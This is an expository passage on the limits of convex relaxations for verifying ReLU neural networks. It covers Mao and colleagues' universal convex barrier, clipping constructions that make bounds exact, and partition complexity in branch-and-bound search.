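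P₁ goes through the network one layer at a time. For each layer, it takes every input vector that the earlier constraints allow, pairs it with the layer's output vector, and forms the convex hull of these pairs. This hull satisfies every valid linear inequality between the two layers, however many neurons the inequality involves. The k-ReLU framework and *PRIMA* compute looser versions of it. P₁ takes a great deal of computation for large networks, so it is mainly used as a theoretical limit on what layer-wise methods can achieve.

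P₁ is exact for networks with one hidden layer, because the output is then linear in the ReLU outputs and taking their convex hull does not change its minimum. With a second hidden layer, P₁ can fail. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose true minimum is 1, although P₁ gives at most 0. A network with these values can be built from one input x between −2 and 2. The first hidden layer computes

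v₁ = ReLU(x),  v₂ = ReLU(−x),

and the rest of the network computes

|v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|,

with each absolute value written as two ReLUs. At least one of v₁ and v₂ is always zero, so at least one of the two terms is 1. The true minimum is therefore 1, reached at x = 1 and x = −1.

The pairs (v₁, v₂) that the network can produce form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 2). Their convex hull is the triangle with those corners, which contains (1, 1). No input produces this point, but it is the midpoint of the pairs for x = 2 and x = −2, so every convex relaxation of the first layer must contain it. The rest of the network outputs 0 at (1, 1), so the P₁ bound is at most 0.

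Later constraints cannot remove the false point, because P₁ makes each layer's constraints valid for every vector that the earlier ones allow. In general, if a network applies f₁ and then f₂, the lower bound from P₁ is at most the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁'s outputs.

Multiplying the example's output by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000, so no fixed limit on the error holds for all networks. The error can also be large relative to the true range. With the same first layer, the network

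v₁ − ReLU(v₁ − v₂)

computes the smaller of v₁ and v₂, which is always 0. At (1, 1) it outputs 1, so P₁ gives a positive upper bound for a network whose output never changes. Mao and colleagues prove that even when the true range has positive width, the P₁ range can be wider by any chosen factor.

### Constraints that span many layers

A natural remedy is to let constraints link layers that are further apart. The relaxation Pᵣ takes the convex hull of all the values in each window of r consecutive layers. In a network with L layers, the window of P_L covers the whole network, so P_L gives the convex hull of the network's input-output pairs and its bounds are exact. Computing that hull is at least as hard as finding the exact optimum, which is NP-hard, so it would be useful if a smaller window, such as one covering 90% of the layers, also gave exact bounds.

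Mao and colleagues prove that no fixed fraction below 100% is enough. They separate the two parts of a network with extra layers that pass values on unchanged. In the example, v₁ and v₂ are never negative, so ReLUs can copy them. With enough of these extra layers, no window can link a layer before them to a layer after them.

The false point (1, 1) then satisfies the constraints in every window. In windows that start before the copies, it is the midpoint of two actual computations, one from x = 2 and one from x = −2, so it lies in the convex hull. Windows that start at the copies or later contain a correct computation that begins from (1, 1). The lower bound is again at most 0.

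The example has five layers, three of weights and two of ReLUs. If each window covers a fraction α of the layers, 6/(1 − α) layers, rounded up, are enough to make the relaxation fail. That is 12 layers with windows of 6 when α is 50%, 60 layers with windows of 54 when it is 90%, and 600 layers with windows of 594 when it is 99%. The network computes the same function in every case.

The argument also works for activation functions such as tanh, which cannot copy a value exactly. Tanh maps −1, 0 and 1 to about −0.76, 0 and 0.76, and multiplying by 1.31 restores the original values. Repeating these two steps carries two real values and their midpoint through as many layers as needed. Because tanh never maps different inputs to the same output, no real input can end up at the false midpoint. The proof covers the sigmoid in the same way. For P₁ alone, Mao and colleagues prove the failure for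 every continuous non-polynomial activation function.

They call the combined result the *universal convex barrier*, because it extends the 2019 barrier for single neurons to joint constraints on any number of neurons. Their statement that it essentially rules out complete verifiers "based solely on any convex relaxation" is too broad, since P_L is a convex relaxation and is exact. The theorem covers only relaxations whose constraints span at most a fixed fraction of the layers, so it does not rule out exact bounds from cuts that span the whole network. GCP-CROWN's cuts can link any layers, and Mao and colleagues describe it as a looser version of P_L.

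### Each relaxation fails on some network

For any fraction α below 1, any input region with more than one point, and any error T, the theorem guarantees that there is a network whose relaxed optimum is at least T below its exact optimum. It does not show that the relaxation fails on every network, or on typical trained ones. P₁ is exact on every network with one hidden layer, and on deeper networks whose layers produce convex sets. The counterexamples contain long runs of copying layers that practical networks would not include.

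The theorem holds even if P₁ and Pᵣ have unlimited time to compute each convex hull, and unlike the hardness results, it does not assume that P ≠ NP.

Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

### Building the answer into the network

Mao and colleagues prove that, for any convex, flat-sided input region X, every ReLU network f can be rewritten as a network g that computes the same function on X and has exact P₁ bounds there.

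The construction adds a clipping subnetwork after the output. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of f on X. For a single output, two ReLUs are enough:

g = M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m)).

For every x in X, f(x) lies between m and M, so both ReLUs receive non-negative inputs and g(x) = f(x). In the relaxation, f may fall outside this range, but the inner ReLU removes values below m and the outer one removes values above M. In the earlier example, the true range is 1 to 2, so the clipped network is

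2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(f − 1)).

Its P₁ lower bound is 1, even though the relaxation still allows f to be 0.

This result shows only that a network with exact bounds exists. It does not provide a verification method, because the subnetwork contains m and M, the numbers a verifier is meant to find.

An earlier version of the proof copied the inputs into every hidden layer. This would not have required knowing the answer in advance, but it does not remove the false point. In the example, copying x gives (2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2) as values of (x, v₁, v₂). Their midpoint, (0, 1, 1), is still in the convex hull and still gives an output of 0.

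The abstract presents exactness through such transformations as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve. For one fixed region, they can. Clipping makes even interval arithmetic exact, because its range for f always contains m and M, and the two ReLUs cut that range down to exactly m and M. On the unit square, for example, interval arithmetic gives

1 − ReLU(1 − max(x₁, x₂))

the correct range of 0 to 1.

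This does not contradict the theorem about the maximum, which is about a single network being exact on every box. On the smaller square where both inputs are at most ½, clipping at 1 has no effect, and the triangle bound is 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5. P₁ is exact on every box for the usual network, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), because that network has only one hidden layer. So for the maximum, at least, multi-neuron relaxations can be exact on every box, which the triangle relaxation cannot achieve with any network.

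### Splitting the input into convex pieces

Another way to make P₁ complete is to divide the input region into pieces on which P₁'s convex hulls add no false points. Mao and colleagues show that this works if each piece is a convex polytope and the set of values it produces after every weight layer is also a convex polytope. If the set entering a layer is exact, the convex hull of the next set is then the set itself, so no layer introduces error. The lowest bound across the pieces is therefore the exact optimum.

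In the example, one cut at x = 0 is enough. For x ≥ 0, the pairs (v₁, v₂) form the single segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which does not contain (1, 1), and P₁ gives the correct minimum of 1. The same holds for x ≤ 0 with v₁ and v₂ exchanged.

Branch and bound makes such cuts by splitting neurons. To compare relaxations, Mao and colleagues define *partition complexity* as the largest number of final pieces that a search can produce, over all orders in which it might split the neurons. The comparison depends on when each search stops:

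- With a single-neuron relaxation, the search keeps splitting a piece until it has no unstable neurons.
- With P₁, the search stops as soon as the piece meets the convexity condition.

Under these rules, P₁ never has a higher partition complexity than the single-neuron relaxation. Once a piece has no unstable neurons, the network is linear on it and the convexity condition holds, so the search with P₁ has stopped by then. Splitting the leaves of any P₁ tree further can therefore produce a tree for the single-neuron relaxation, which has at least as many pieces.

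In the example, neurons switch at x = −1, 0 and 1, so the single-neuron search always ends with four pieces. With P₁, the search ends with only two pieces if it splits at 0 first. If it splits at 1 and −1 first, the piece around 0 still violates the condition, and the search again ends with four. Partition complexity is the number of pieces under the worst splitting order, so it is four for both.

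The rule for single-neuron relaxations also makes them look worse than they are in practice. For |x₁ − x₂| on the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds without any split, yet the rule requires two pieces. A practical verifier would stop immediately if these bounds were enough to decide the property.

Interval arithmetic can do much worse. It cannot give an exact upper bound for x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) on the unit square, even if a verifier divides the square into any finite number of boxes. One box includes the corner (1, 1) and has the form p ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, q ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, with p < 1. The upper bound on that box is 1 + (1 − p), which is greater than the true maximum of 1.

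The largest difference that Mao and colleagues report is for the maximum of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. The network compares x₁ with x₂, then compares the larger with x₃, and so on. P₁ needs only one piece because the running maximum and the remaining inputs still fill a complete box after each comparison, so the convexity condition holds throughout. A search with a single-neuron relaxation that splits the first comparison, then the second, and so on, ends with 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces, because each split leaves two copies of the same problem with one input fewer. For 20 inputs, that is 524,288.

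This exponential gap depends on the order of the splits. If a verifier splits the last comparison first and stops splitting a branch once its bounds are exact, one of the two branches needs no further splits, because the output there is x_d. On the other branch, the output is the maximum of the first d − 1 inputs. Continuing backward through the comparisons gives only d pieces, which for d = 20 means 20 instead of 524,288.

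The running time also depends on the time spent per piece, and P₁ may take far longer on each one. For this network, P₁ stays fast because the number of constraints it adds grows only linearly with d. For general networks, Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work, because finding suitable pieces and merging redundant ones can require a lot of computation.
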